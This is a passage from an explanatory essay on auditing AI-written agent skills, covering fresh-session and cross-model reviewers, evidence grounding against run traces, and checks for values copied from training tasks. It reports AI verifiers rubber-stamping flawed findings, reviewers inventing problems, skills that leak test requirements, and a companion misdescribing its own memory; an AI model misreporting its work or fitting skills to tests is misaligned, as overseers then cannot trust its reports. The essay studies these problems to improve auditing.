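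#### Problems with the measurement

In the first run, 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews in fresh sessions were in English, while most reviews in the other conditions were in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the measured score, because the scoring program looked for words from the Korean descriptions of the errors. The direction of the net effect is unknown.

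That program gave each finding points for its location, its keywords and the type of error it named. A finding needed two points to count as a match, and naming the exact line earned three, so a reviewer could get credit for the right line with the wrong explanation. Reporting a real defect that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. Song did not check the matches by hand.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) describes a later experiment with the same artifacts and model, but nearly all the reviews were in Korean and the matching program could handle Korean word endings. A single fresh review found 52.9% of the planted errors, with an F1 of 37.6%. Song attributes the rise over the earlier experiment to the new matching program, since the original reviews gave comparable values when scored with it. A fresh session therefore finds about a quarter or about half of the errors, depending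 on how matches are counted. The experiment had no same-session condition, so it does not settle whether a fresh session is better.

The design may also understate the value of a fresh session. The errors were added after the writing was finished, so the original conversation contained no decisions or arguments that led to them. When an author makes its own mistake, its context may contain reasoning that supports the mistake. Each artifact also came from a fixed prompt, which probably kept the conversation short. Song puts a typical production session at 50,000 tokens or more, compared with about 5,000 for a fresh review, so the experiment may not have captured the effect of a long context.

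By the original scoring, fresh sessions found 48% of factual errors and 37% of internal contradictions, but only 19% of missing elements and 13% of problems that would arise in a real environment. The last two types resemble common faults in skills, such as a missing script or an instruction that fails when another agent follows it. Just asking a fresh session to look for errors may not be enough to find them.

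### An auditor that has the task and the traces

SkillEvolver's Auditor also receives the task, so it is closer to the reviewer that saw the original request than to the one that saw only the artifact. The reviewer with the request had an F1 of 23.8%, but its difference from the artifact-only reviewer was not robust, so the result does not show that auditors should work without the task. Song gave GPT-5.4 the same two kinds of prompt, and it scored 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it. Two Gemini models did 2 to 3 points better without the request, but Song did not test whether those differences were more than chance. An auditor needs the task in any case to recognise copied values.

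None of Song's reviewers had traces, which could give an auditor an advantage over a reviewer that sees only the text. *VeriHarness* explains that several attempts at a task can reveal conflicting values or interpretations that a single attempt would not. A verifier can then look up a source or repeat a calculation to decide between them. Suppose the model assumed in one spreadsheet run that the amounts were in column F, but read the headers first in another. The difference would prompt an auditor to ask whether the amounts are always in column F. This advantage comes from better evidence, so it would exist even if authors had no bias towards their own work. The traces would also help an author that went back to them.

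#### Agreeing with earlier conclusions

An auditor can also be too ready to accept what it reads. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a small pilot that used a chain of three roles on three of the 30 artifacts. A worker reviewed the artifacts and made 15 findings. A verifier saw each finding with the worker's reasoning and confirmed or rejected it, and a director then ruled on the confirmed ones. The verifier confirmed all 15 and the director accepted all 15, so the two extra stages did not change the result.

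The worker was sometimes wrong. The three artifacts contained 15 planted errors, and the F1 of 0.329 implies that only about five of the findings matched one. Some of the rest may have been real defects that nobody had planted, but Song describes others as borderline or arguable, and the verifier wrote confident justifications for those too.

Song concludes that the verifier failed because it could see the worker's conclusions. That may be right, but the pilot had no verifier that judged the findings without seeing the reasoning, so its results can't separate this cause from others. For example, the verifier may have shared the worker's idea of what counts as an error. A skill auditor faces a similar risk when the skill gives reasons for its instructions.

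#### Asking for another look

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song also tested whether a fresh reviewer improves when it can question the author. A first reviewer read the artifact and asked questions, and a new author session answered them. A second reviewer then read this exchange and looked for further errors. The combined reviews found 3.03 of the five errors in each artifact, up from 2.64 with a single review, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 and F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. In an early trial, some reviewers stopped reviewing the artifact and criticised the author's answers instead.

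The answers were of little use. Reviewers who saw only the questions had an F1 of 29.3%, which was not significantly different from that of reviewers who also saw the answers. This gives some support to leaving the author out of the audit, although the author session that answered had not seen the original conversation either.

A second review that started from scratch did worse still, with an F1 of 26.3%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which penalised the second review for repeating errors the first had found. Even excluding the repeats, false alarms nearly doubled. Song suggests that a reviewer under pressure to find something new starts to invent problems. An audit that runs after every revision could have the same effect if its instructions imply there must be something left to fix.

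### Gaps that the author and the auditor share

A new session changes the model's context but not its weights. If training leads the author to write, wrongly, that a file format stores lengths in millimetres, a fresh session of the same model is likely to make the same mistake.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much this matters for problems with known answers. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. One model solved a problem, and a verifier then judged whether the answer was correct. The verifier was the same model, another from the same family (such as a larger version), or a model from a different family. Even a model judging its own answers was given only the problem and the answer, much as a fresh auditor would be.

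The researchers wanted to know how much a system would gain by asking the solver for new answers until the verifier accepted one. They defined the gain as

gain = precision of the verifier − accuracy of the solver

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that pass the verifier are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however accurate the solver is.

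On average, gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar.

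Reasoning training raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35% on average and made them better at checking answers from other model families, but it reduced the gain from checking their own. One likely explanation is that these models already check their work while solving the problem, which leaves less for another check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

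These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and current frontier models are much stronger. The tasks were also narrower than a skill audit, because the verifier had no traces and could not run anything. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a clean context is enough to make a strong author a good auditor of its own skills.

Verification helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer, such as a completed sudoku, can be much easier than finding it. It helped less with questions of fact, because a verifier that lacks the fact has no other way to judge the answer. By the same reasoning, a fresh session of the author's model should be able to tell whether a filename in the skill also appears in the training data, since it is given both. It should be much less able to judge whether the skill recommends the right method for estimating floods.

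### A different model as the auditor

Using another developer's model may not avoid shared gaps, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In its largest dataset, with 349 models, having the same developer raised that rate by 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Song quotes a result for one leaderboard, where two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses among the three wrong options.

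In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrongly. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, but it shows that models from different developers can agree on a wrong answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods are partly responsible. The correlations probably overstate how similar the models' knowledge is, because when an unlikely event happens, all forecasters err in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

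#### Song's test with reviewers from other developers

*When Does a Second Model Help?* is closer to an audit, because the models reviewed whole documents instead of choosing between answers. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the 30 artifacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. With the same instructions and no access to the original request, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over a fresh Claude session was not statistically significant. The results for different kinds of artifact varied more:

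| Reviewer, artifact only | Code | Tutorials | Presentation scripts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% | 32.1% |

Claude did best on the code, but on the tutorials, every condition with an outside model scored higher than every condition with Claude, including those that gave the reviewer the original request. The tutorials are the nearest comparison to a skill, which is mostly written instructions. Song did not calculate the uncertainty of these figures, and the language problem may have lowered Claude's scores. A skill with many scripts might also benefit from a reviewer that is good at reading the author's code.

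The outside models found somewhat different errors. Two fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 52% on average, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first run, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. The difference was statistically significant.

It is less clear that the difference between the models caused the improvement. On the 29 artifacts where all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Using a different model was not enough on its own, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, no better than Claude's same-session review.

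An outside auditor may also reject things it doesn't recognise. Song sorted the outside models' false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 of 1,995 to gaps in those models' knowledge. In 136 of those cases, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool related to the author's model did not exist. Skills often describe recent software or a company's internal tools, so an auditor could send back a sound instruction for the same reason. The traces would help, because a successful run that used the tool is good evidence that it exists.

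## Checking each instruction against the recorded runs

In SkillEvolver's third check, the Auditor looks for commands with wording such as "use X, not Y", "never" or "required". It flags each one that it cannot trace to a recorded run, unless any model would obviously know it from training.

The exemption stops the Auditor from flagging routine advice, such as closing a file after reading it. But if the author and the Auditor share an unfounded assumption, like the one about millimetres in the 3D-scan skill, the Auditor may exempt it as common knowledge.

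The check can also flag a correct rule if the author learned it from the training task's tests and no run supports it.

It is unclear how much this check affects the verdict, because Zhang and colleagues mark seven of the nine checks as critical and this is not one of them. An unsupported "never" would still keep the skill from being promoted if promotion requires a clean audit, but the paper's two accounts of the verdict differ on whether it does.

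### An invented example

Suppose four agents had to total the payments in an expenses workbook. All four listed the sheets first, and none of them saved the workbook. They differed in other ways, including which of two Python libraries, openpyxl or pandas, they used to read the file:

| Run | Library | Rows marked "void" | Compared total with summary sheet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | openpyxl | Skipped | Yes | Passed |
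| 2 | pandas | Skipped | Yes | Passed |
| 3 | openpyxl | Included | No | Failed |
| 4 | pandas | Included | No | Failed |

The author then writes this skill: "List the sheets first. Skip rows marked 'void' and compare your total with the summary sheet. Use openpyxl, because pandas misreads the amounts. Never save the workbook, because saving deletes its charts."

The auditor splits the text into separate claims, since one sentence can contain both a sound claim and a doubtful one. It then looks for the runs behind each claim:

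| Claim | What the runs show | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| List the sheets first | All four agents did this | Supported |
| Skip "void" rows | Both successful agents did this, and neither failed agent did | Supported |
| Compare the total with the summary sheet | Both successful agents did this, and neither failed agent did | Supported |
| pandas misreads the amounts | Run 2 used pandas and got the right total | Contradicted |
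| Saving deletes the charts | No agent saved the workbook | Unsupported |

The author should remove any claim that the runs contradict. A claim that the runs neither support nor contradict may still be true, so the author could test it or present it as a guess. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) make a similar distinction in *Where the Evidence Lives*, their audit of what an AI companion tells users about itself. They compare each statement with logs and source code and classify it as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Users rated the companion's memory at or above the midpoint of the scale, but the logs showed that two of its three memory layers had never run the step meant to build up knowledge over time.

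### Automatic checks on each claim

The commercial service that Chalef and colleagues describe checks skills claim by claim. One model proposes a change to a skill and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary code confirms that those events exist, and a second model, called the Curator, marks each claim as supported or unsupported. An unsupported claim blocks only the change that contains it.

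The service accepts only successful attempts with independent confirmation as support for a step. Failed attempts can support a warning about what goes wrong. A failure and its successful retry count as one piece of support, because they are not independent. A skill with one piece of support is "provisional", and one with two or more is "corroborated".

The amount of support affects how high a skill appears in search results, through a weight w:

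w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of independent pieces of support, t is the number of later uses with a confirmed result, and s is how many of those uses succeeded. The constant k sets how much the original evidence counts. Before anyone has used the skill, w is 1/2 with one piece of support and 2/3 with two. If k is 4 and a provisional skill succeeds in one of four uses, w falls to 3/8.

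The code can confirm that a cited event happened, but the Curator has to judge whether the event supports the claim. Chalef and colleagues evaluate the effect of the finished skills, which doesn't show how often the Curator's judgements are right.

### Three strengths of support

"Supported" can mean several things. In the invented example, the runs show only that agents listed the sheets. The agents that failed did this too, so there is no sign that it helped.

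The evidence for skipping "void" rows is stronger, because the action occurred in the successful runs and not in the failed ones. SkillEvolver looks for this kind of difference when it edits a skill. But comparing the total with the summary sheet fits the results equally well. Only one of the two actions may have caused the success, and we can't tell which from four results.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence just by reading finished transcripts. In their example, from a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service. That figure may only reflect how the benchmark was designed, rather than any special vulnerability to such responses, because 84.6% of the labelled test cases delivered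 the attack that way.

An auditor doesn't need proof of cause for every instruction. Listing the sheets takes little effort, even if it turns out to be useless. A ban such as "never use pandas" needs stronger evidence, because it can stop an agent from using a method that works.

### Why four runs rarely establish a cause

With only four runs, two of them successful, details often match the successes by chance. Suppose a detail unrelated to success appears in two of the runs. There are six possible pairs of runs, so the detail has a one in six chance of appearing in exactly the two that succeeded. If the traces contain 30 such details, about five will match by chance.

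SkillEvolver's strategies also differ in several ways at once. This variety helps the author discover a method that works, but makes it harder to tell which choice mattered. Three choices with two options each give eight combinations, but there are only four runs. An agent may also pass once and fail the next time with the same strategy.

A controlled test would need many more runs. If an instruction raises the pass rate from 50% to 75%, a standard calculation gives about 55 runs with the instruction and 55 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

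One run can be convincing when the software's output shows the cause. In a SkillEvolver planning task, agents copied a notation from the task's example, and the program that reads the plans rejected it with an error. If a trace showed the program rejecting a plan and then accepting the same plan in another notation, an auditor would have good reason to believe the notation mattered.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests causes by altering one step of a run, letting the agent continue from there, and measuring how the results change. Shah reports that, on one benchmark, the best methods that rely on a model's reading of the trace identify the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. The evidence for the replay method is also limited, since Shah validated it on artificial examples with known causes.

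Replays are also hard to do properly. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that a full rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test, so its system edits the context at a single decision point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random 20% of the time. Restored copies of each state always matched one another, but in 20 of the 24 cases they differed from the original run because the saved states omitted the position of the random number generator.

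Testing a whole skill is easier than testing each of its instructions. *SkillGen* (2026) describes a system that compares successful and failed runs to write candidate skills, tests them on separate cases, and keeps the one with the largest net benefit. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares one run with a skill and one without it on each of 49 programming tasks, and records differences in what the agents read, write and execute. To find out which instruction caused a difference, researchers would have to remove instructions one at a time and rerun the agents.

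### Scoring a whole skill by its words

*Evidence Over Plans* measures grounding with one score for the whole skill, the Posterior Distillation Index (PDI). In its system, a "teacher" model attempts a task up to seven times. After each failure, it rewrites a memo that includes verified facts and a strategy for the next attempt. Once the teacher succeeds, the system turns the record into a skill for "student" models, which are usually cheaper.

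PDI compares how often each word appears in different parts of this record. The similarity of two texts with word distributions P and Q is

ψ(P, Q) = 1 − ½ KL(P‖M) − ½ KL(Q‖M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum over all words w of P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)). The similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no words. The index combines three measures:

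- Execution grounding (φ_exec) is the similarity between the skill and the commands from the successful attempt.
- Plan copying (φ_plan) is the similarity between the skill and the strategies in the memos.
- Memo ossification (φ_oss) is the average similarity between consecutive attempts in their verified facts and failed tests. It is high when the teacher keeps the same beliefs and repeats the same failures.

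PDI = z(φ_exec) − z(φ_plan) − z(φ_oss)

The function z expresses each measure as a number of standard deviations above or below its average across tasks. A high PDI means that the skill is closer to what worked than to what the teacher had planned, and that the teacher's understanding changed between attempts.

The researchers tested whether PDI predicted how much a skill helped students on tasks they had failed without it. The rank correlation was 0.364, a moderate relationship. The reported p-value is below one in a million, but it treats results from seven students using the same skills as separate evidence. A comparison of whole tasks gave a less striking p-value of 0.028. Average gains, on a scale where 1 is full completion of a task, varied as follows:

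| | High execution grounding | Low execution grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Low plan copying | +0.377 | +0.321 |
| High plan copying | +0.143 | +0.028 |

Avoiding old plans made more difference here than resembling the successful commands. But removing execution grounding from the index reduced the index's correlation on held-out tasks to almost zero, so the table may understate the importance of execution grounding.

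The system can also estimate PDI while the teacher is still working. After a low score, it prompts the teacher to reconsider its assumptions, and after a second low score in a row, it also withholds the old strategy. On tasks where scores had stayed low, this raised the pass rates of five student models by 12 to 33 percentage points. The researchers chose those tasks for their low original scores, so another try might have improved some of the skills anyway.

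PDI cannot replace checking each claim. "Use openpyxl, not pandas" and "use pandas, not openpyxl" contain the same words, so they would get the same score. Copying from the training task can also raise the score, and the main experiment tested each skill on the task it came from. For a mathematical proof, the skill written with PDI's guidance included the complete proof. One student then needed 5 commands instead of 15, but this is weak evidence that the skill would help with a different proof.

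### Linking instructions to a written policy

Some skills come from written rules instead of runs. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at BMO Financial Group that checks documents submitted with mortgage applications. A model turns the bank's policies into skills, and its prompt requires every check in a skill to trace to a specific section of the source policy. The skill records the section numbers so a reviewer can look them up.

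These links are easier to assess than links to traces because a policy section states what an agent must do, while a trace shows only what one agent did. But a faithful skill may still work badly. On 210 test cases with up to three tries each, agents using skills converted directly from the policies solved 23.3%, compared with 21.0% for agents that had the policies in their prompt. Shu and colleagues explain that the policies were for human auditors and left edge cases unclear. Expert edits to the skills raised the share solved to 60.0%, and ESCROW's revisions, based on reviewers' feedback about past errors, raised it to 80.0%.

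The prompt for these later revisions does not repeat the rule about tracing each check to the policy. One revised skill includes an instruction for agents to take an employee's base pay from the printed line rather than calculate it from the hourly rate. That instruction came from reviewers' notes, so a link to the policy alone would not explain it. ESCROW records every change, which gives a reviewer another way to find where a rule came from.

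### A supported rule that fails on another form

The court-form case shows that an instruction can be well supported by the runs and still be wrong. The rule to leave unmentioned fields empty was right for the medical form but wrong for the court form, where every run with the skill failed, whether the author had used one cycle or two.

Most of the skill's instructions were correct. Agents using it passed 43 of the 47 tests, including those that depended on handling the PDF properly. All four failures involved the boxes that needed a "no".

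Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the Auditor flagged the rule about empty fields. But an auditor looking for support for the rule would probably have found some, because the rule was right for the form in the traces. More runs on that form would only have made the support look stronger.

The evidence supported a narrower claim, that agents should leave unmentioned fields empty on this medical form. An auditor could therefore ask whether an instruction covers more situations than the runs do. When a skill has one piece of support, Chalef and colleagues require its stated uses to stay within the tools and environments in the evidence. This requirement might not have helped here, since both tasks involved filling in PDF forms. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between a skill's assumptions and the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest developing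 skills on examples from several subject areas, so that a skill's author can see when a rule changes.

### Steps that the author left out

In the slide-formatting case, the skill covered automatic numbering and where to place shapes, but left out the command the successful agent used to centre the text.

Every instruction in that skill could have been well supported. Checking the written instructions can show what share of a skill's claims have evidence, but to find omissions, the auditor has to start from the successful run and check what the skill leaves out. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this kind of coverage check while the author is writing the skill, but they give no detailed procedure or test results. The fifth item on the Auditor's current list is also called "coverage", but it flags mechanical tasks that the skill has no script for.

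To carry out the proposed check, an author could list every operation in the successful run that affected the finished slides, and note whether the skill includes it, whether any model would do it unprompted, or whether it is irrelevant. The command to centre the text should then appear as a gap in the skill, even if no failed run had revealed it.

The hard part is deciding what to leave out. A long trace contains false starts and incidental choices, and a skill that kept them all would be long and tied to one task. But *Evidence Over Plans* found that, for most student models, skills tended to help less when they were very short compared with the traces they came from.

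ESCROW has an easier version of this problem. A separate prompt compares the bank's policies with its skills and lists clauses that no skill covers. This works because a policy consists of rules someone has already judged important, whereas a trace doesn't indicate which of its lines matter.

Chalef and colleagues keep a successful trace available for later revisions until an accepted change cites it. The service then stops offering it as new evidence. In the slide case, an instruction about placing shapes could have made the trace unavailable before anyone noticed the centring.

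A coverage check also can't find a step that no agent took. It could have found the missing command for centred text, but the author couldn't have learned from the medical-form runs to tick "no" on a court form.

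## Checking for names and values copied from the training task

A filename copied from the training task can pass a check against the traces, because every successful agent opened that file. SkillEvolver therefore has five more checks for details that belong only to that task. Zhang and colleagues class all five as critical.

### Five checks applied to an invented skill

In this invented example, the training task is to report the March sales of a shop chain, Harbour Stationery, without cancelled orders or value added tax (VAT). The workbook, march.xlsx, has a sheet called "Shops" with the amounts in column F and a status number for each order. A second sheet explains that status 9 means cancelled. The author writes this skill:

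> **Name:** stationery-shop-sales
>
> **Description:** Totals the monthly sales of Harbour Stationery's shops.
>
> **Instructions:** Open march.xlsx and run total.py, which adds up column F of the sheet "Shops". Leave out rows with status 9. Amounts are typically below 900, so ignore anything higher. Divide the total by 1.2 to remove VAT.

| Check | What counts as a violation | Violation in the invented skill |
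|---|---|---|
| 1. Framing | The name or description uses a business term from the training task instead of naming the general operation | "stationery-shop-sales" |
| 2. Literal values | The skill contains filenames, field names or names of organisations from the training task, or vague numerical claims | "march.xlsx", "typically below 900" |
| 4. Fixed structure | A script uses a fixed column, sheet or key without first reading what the file contains | total.py always reads column F of "Shops" |
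| 6. Matching strings | A string of four or more characters is also a filename, field name or value in the training data | "march.xlsx", "Shops" |
| 7. Missing derivation | A command includes a value that may change, with no instruction to work it out again and no evidence that it stays the same | "Leave out rows with status 9" |

Two of the checks also cover scripts that may reproduce the training solution. The check for literal values also flags any script over 200 lines and treats one over 400 lines as critical. The check for fixed structure flags any script with three or more branches that depend on keywords in a description, because such a script may be choosing between ready-made answers.

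The author could repair the skill like this:

> **Name:** spreadsheet-sales-totals
>
> **Description:** Adds up sales in a spreadsheet, leaving out cancelled orders and VAT.
>
> **Instructions:** List the workbooks and open the one for the period in the task. Read its sheet names and column headers, then give total.py the sheet and column that hold the amounts. Look up the status code for cancelled orders and leave out those rows. Report unusually large amounts, but keep them in the total unless you find evidence of an error. Remove VAT at the rate that applies to the goods. At the standard UK rate of 20%, divide by 1.2.

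The new text still contains 1.2, but now includes the conditions under which it applies. Agents also have more work because they have to find the file, sheet, column and status code themselves.

Real skills have similar faults. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) quotes three skills that existing methods learned from training tasks. One hard-codes the column names and the output file, and another requires every run to create a summary file, whatever the task asks for.

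### What a text search can decide

An ordinary program can check for matching strings by collecting the filenames, headers and values in the training data and searching the skill for each of them. Zhang and colleagues call all nine of their checks "mechanical", but assign them to the Auditor, a language model that could overlook a match in a long skill. A program could also do much of the check for fixed structure by finding scripts that name a column but never read the headers.

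A match doesn't prove that the author copied anything. If a column in the training data has the header "Date" or "Total", a general skill may contain the same word. A search also misses some copied details. In the invented skill, "F", "9" and "1.2" are too short to count, and "the March workbook" would identify the file without repeating its name. The rule about empty fields that failed on the court form contained no copied string.

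Deciding whether a value is right for the whole class of tasks or only for this one is harder. "Leave out rows with status 9" and "divide by 1.2" both give the right result on the training task, but status 9 is one company's code, while 1.2 follows from UK tax law. Even 1.2 would be wrong for sales in Ireland, which has a different rate, or for printed books, which have a zero rate in the UK. An auditor has to know what tasks the skill is meant for to judge such values, so searching the text isn't enough.

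You can't tell from the traces either, because the code for a cancelled order is 9 in all of them. If the author has marked the code as likely to change, an agent should look it up in one of the traces, but the lookup doesn't prove that the code ever differs. The author also decides what to mark after seeing only one task, and Zhang and colleagues don't list the marks among the Auditor's inputs.

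### Varying the training task

A second version of the training task would provide better evidence. Suppose the new workbook is called april-sales.xlsx, has the amounts in column D and uses status 4 for cancelled orders. The original skill would fail because march.xlsx doesn't exist. Even with the filename corrected, it would add up the wrong column and leave out the wrong rows, although dividing by 1.2 would still work.

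*FailForge* (2026) shows that testing guidance only on the problem it came from can favour guidance that transfers worse. It gave an agent one more attempt at programming problems the agent had failed to solve, with either a skill or a hint. Hints led to more solutions than skills when the guidance came from the same problem, but skills led to more when it came from another problem in the same code repository. Skills kept 59.3% of their same-problem successes, compared with 20.8% for hints.

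*Work2Skill* (2026) made one variant of each of 64 computer tasks by changing names, parameters or constraints. The variant of a flight booking task, for example, had a new destination, date and seat preference. A model helped rewrite the tasks and the marking criteria, and people checked the results. Skills learned from the original tasks still helped all four models tested on the variants. But each variant used the same application as its original, so the test couldn't expose details in the skills that were specific to the application.

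One extra task may not be enough. Suppose a value differs from the training value in a share p of all the tasks a skill is meant for. If a developer picks n more of those tasks at random, the probability that none of them reveals the difference is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 30%, there is a 34% chance that none of three more tasks would reveal the difference, and it would take nine tasks to bring that chance below 5%.

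The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample. If a developer generates them instead, any value the developer doesn't change will look permanent. SkillEvolver already generates its training tasks from benchmark tasks by replacing the filenames and data while keeping the format of the tests and the expected output. It could generate a second training task the same way without revealing the held-out one. But if the generator always kept status 9, the Auditor would have no reason to question it.

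### SkillsBench's rules and its automated audit

Human-written skills can also give away answers, so benchmark developers need similar checks. Li and colleagues bar skills in SkillsBench from containing task-specific filenames, paths, identifiers or constants. Skills also can't include commands that solve the task, references to test cases, or expected outputs, and contributors must write each skill independently of the benchmark task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a later benchmark, has a similar rule.

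An agent based on Claude checks every submission for leaks, and the benchmark rejects any task that fails. After this and three other automated checks, a maintainer reviews the submission for at least 30 minutes. The agent does much the same job as SkillEvolver's Auditor, but it looks for overlap between the skill and the task's solution, so it can catch a copied answer that doesn't appear in the input data. Li and colleagues don't report a rate of false acceptances or false rejections for the audit.

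Some of Li and colleagues' advice on writing skills is hard to reconcile with the rules. They studied the ten tasks where human-written skills helped most, with an average gain of 67.0 percentage points. Several of those skills stated the exact file format that the test inspected or a property that it required. The researchers recommend including such details when an agent couldn't work them out. Two auditors may therefore disagree about whether the same sentence is useful expertise or a leaked test condition.

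There is a similar conflict over descriptions. Li and colleagues found that the most helpful skills had descriptions specific enough for an agent to recognise the task at once, while SkillEvolver's framing check penalises terms borrowed from the training task. Yet in SkillEvolver's own results for the planning task with the rejected notation, agents weren't opening the skill, so the author rewrote the description to name the SkillsBench task and warn about the error. The pass rate on the held-out task rose from 0 to 100% with no change to the body of the skill. But the held-out task was a version of the same benchmark task, so this result doesn't show whether agents would open the skill for a planning problem with another name.

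### Rewriting values as steps of discovery

*SkillRevise* lets the model use any filename, value or error message from the current task while repairing a skill. But in the finished skill, the model must replace paths, data layouts and values with steps for finding or checking them. For example, "Open march.xlsx" would become "find the workbook for the period in the task".

In one of its examples, a web shop's checkout took 916 milliseconds, but the test allowed only 800. The system judged the first version of the skill too specific and too certain. The revised version told agents to find the project's own tests and time limits, measure where the delay occurred, make a small change and rerun the failing test. The agent then retried the same task and passed.

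The prompt for the first draft allows fixed paths, versions and commands if they are "verified invariants", meaning values that someone has confirmed never change. But the model writes that draft before it has any results from running the skill, so it may have little basis for calling anything verified.

The researchers also inspected by hand a sample of finished skills, revision records and stored repair advice, and found no direct leaks of answers. They acknowledge that this can't prove every intermediate draft was free of leaks, and that feedback from tests can still encourage a model to fit the skill to those tests. Because they checked only a sample, some finished skills could also contain unnoticed leaks.

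*SkillRevise* lists copied or overly specific details as the main cause of failure in only 2 of 122 revisions. That is weak evidence that copying was rare, because copied values seldom cause failures on the task they came from.

### Scoring requirements that appear only in the skill

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, looked for a less obvious kind of leak in SkillsBench. They compared the prompts, reference solutions, test scripts and human-written skills, searching for requirements that the tests enforced and the skill explained but the prompt left out. They found clear evidence of this in three tasks:

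| Task | Information missing from the prompt | Score without skill | Score with skill | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an earthquake to a plate boundary | Which map projection to use | 4.9% | 77.1% | 72.2 |
| Protein data in a spreadsheet | The saved file must contain calculated results as well as formulas | 9.3% | 85.2% | 75.9 |
| Flood risk at gauging stations | What counts as a flood | 1.6% | 77.8% | 76.2 |

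The mean gain on these tasks was 74.6 points, compared with 18.7 across all results in the audit. The three tasks made up 4% of those results but 18% of the total gain. Without them, the overall mean would fall to 16.1 points.

For the first two tasks, Zhang and Long confirmed the problem by running the official tests on outputs that differed only in whether they met the missing requirement. They prepared two copies of the protein workbook with the same 143 formulas, but stored the formulas' results in only one. That copy passed all six tests, while the other passed three. A workbook can lack stored results because some Python libraries write formulas to a spreadsheet without calculating them.

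The evidence on the flood task comes from reading the code. Li and colleagues credit the large gain on this task to a standard statistical method named in the skill. Zhang and Long found that the skill also specifies which official flood level to use and how to count a flood day, so these definitions may explain part of the gain.

Zhang and Long don't accuse anyone of writing skills to suit the tests. Recalculating a spreadsheet before saving it is good practice. All three skills also teach other useful things, so it is unclear how much of the 74.6 points comes from the missing requirements. Researchers could find out by adding the requirements to the prompts and running the agents again. Zhang and Long have published revised prompts for this but haven't run the experiment.

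Their audit also shows why a suspicious string needs a closer look. In a task about economic data, the test script had the same setting as the protein task's script, which makes it read only stored results. This looked like another hidden requirement, but Zhang and Long dropped the case after finding that the script recalculates the file first.

A simple search would have caught other problems. Four tasks included folders named after job titles, such as "senior-data-engineer", alongside the real skills. Nine of the 53 files in these folders contained unfinished text such as "TODO: Implement actual functionality". They passed the benchmark's automated validation because it checked the header of each skill but didn't search for placeholders. Zhang and Long found no evidence that the folders harmed performance, probably because agents rarely open files they don't need.

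The no-skill condition wasn't always free of skills either. OpenHands, one of the harnesses, listed 48 built-in skills in four of the six no-skill runs and in 155 of the 184 with-skill runs that the maintainers examined.

A skill can also give poor advice even if it has no leaks. For an exam-timetabling task, the skill recommended a mathematical model that would need about 245,000 yes-or-no variables, while the reference solution used a much lighter search method. A leak check would not flag this. Zhang and Long didn't test whether the heavier method would finish in time, and the task showed no statistically significant loss.

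### A map projection that is both expertise and answer

The earthquake task is the hardest of these cases to judge. The agent has to find the earthquake on the Pacific plate furthest from the plate's boundary and report the distance. The data give positions in degrees, so the agent needs a way to convert them to kilometres. The skill for this task, *Geospatial Analysis with GeoPandas*, includes an instruction to use a suitable map projection, a method of representing the globe on a flat surface. A public copy of the skill, OpenSkillIndex's *Skillsbench geospatial-analysis*, lists the projection EPSG:4087 for distance calculations.

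Zhang and Long tried three methods. All of them picked out the same earthquake, but they gave different distances:

| Method | Distance | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Great-circle distance (shortest route over the globe) | 3,552.98 km | No |
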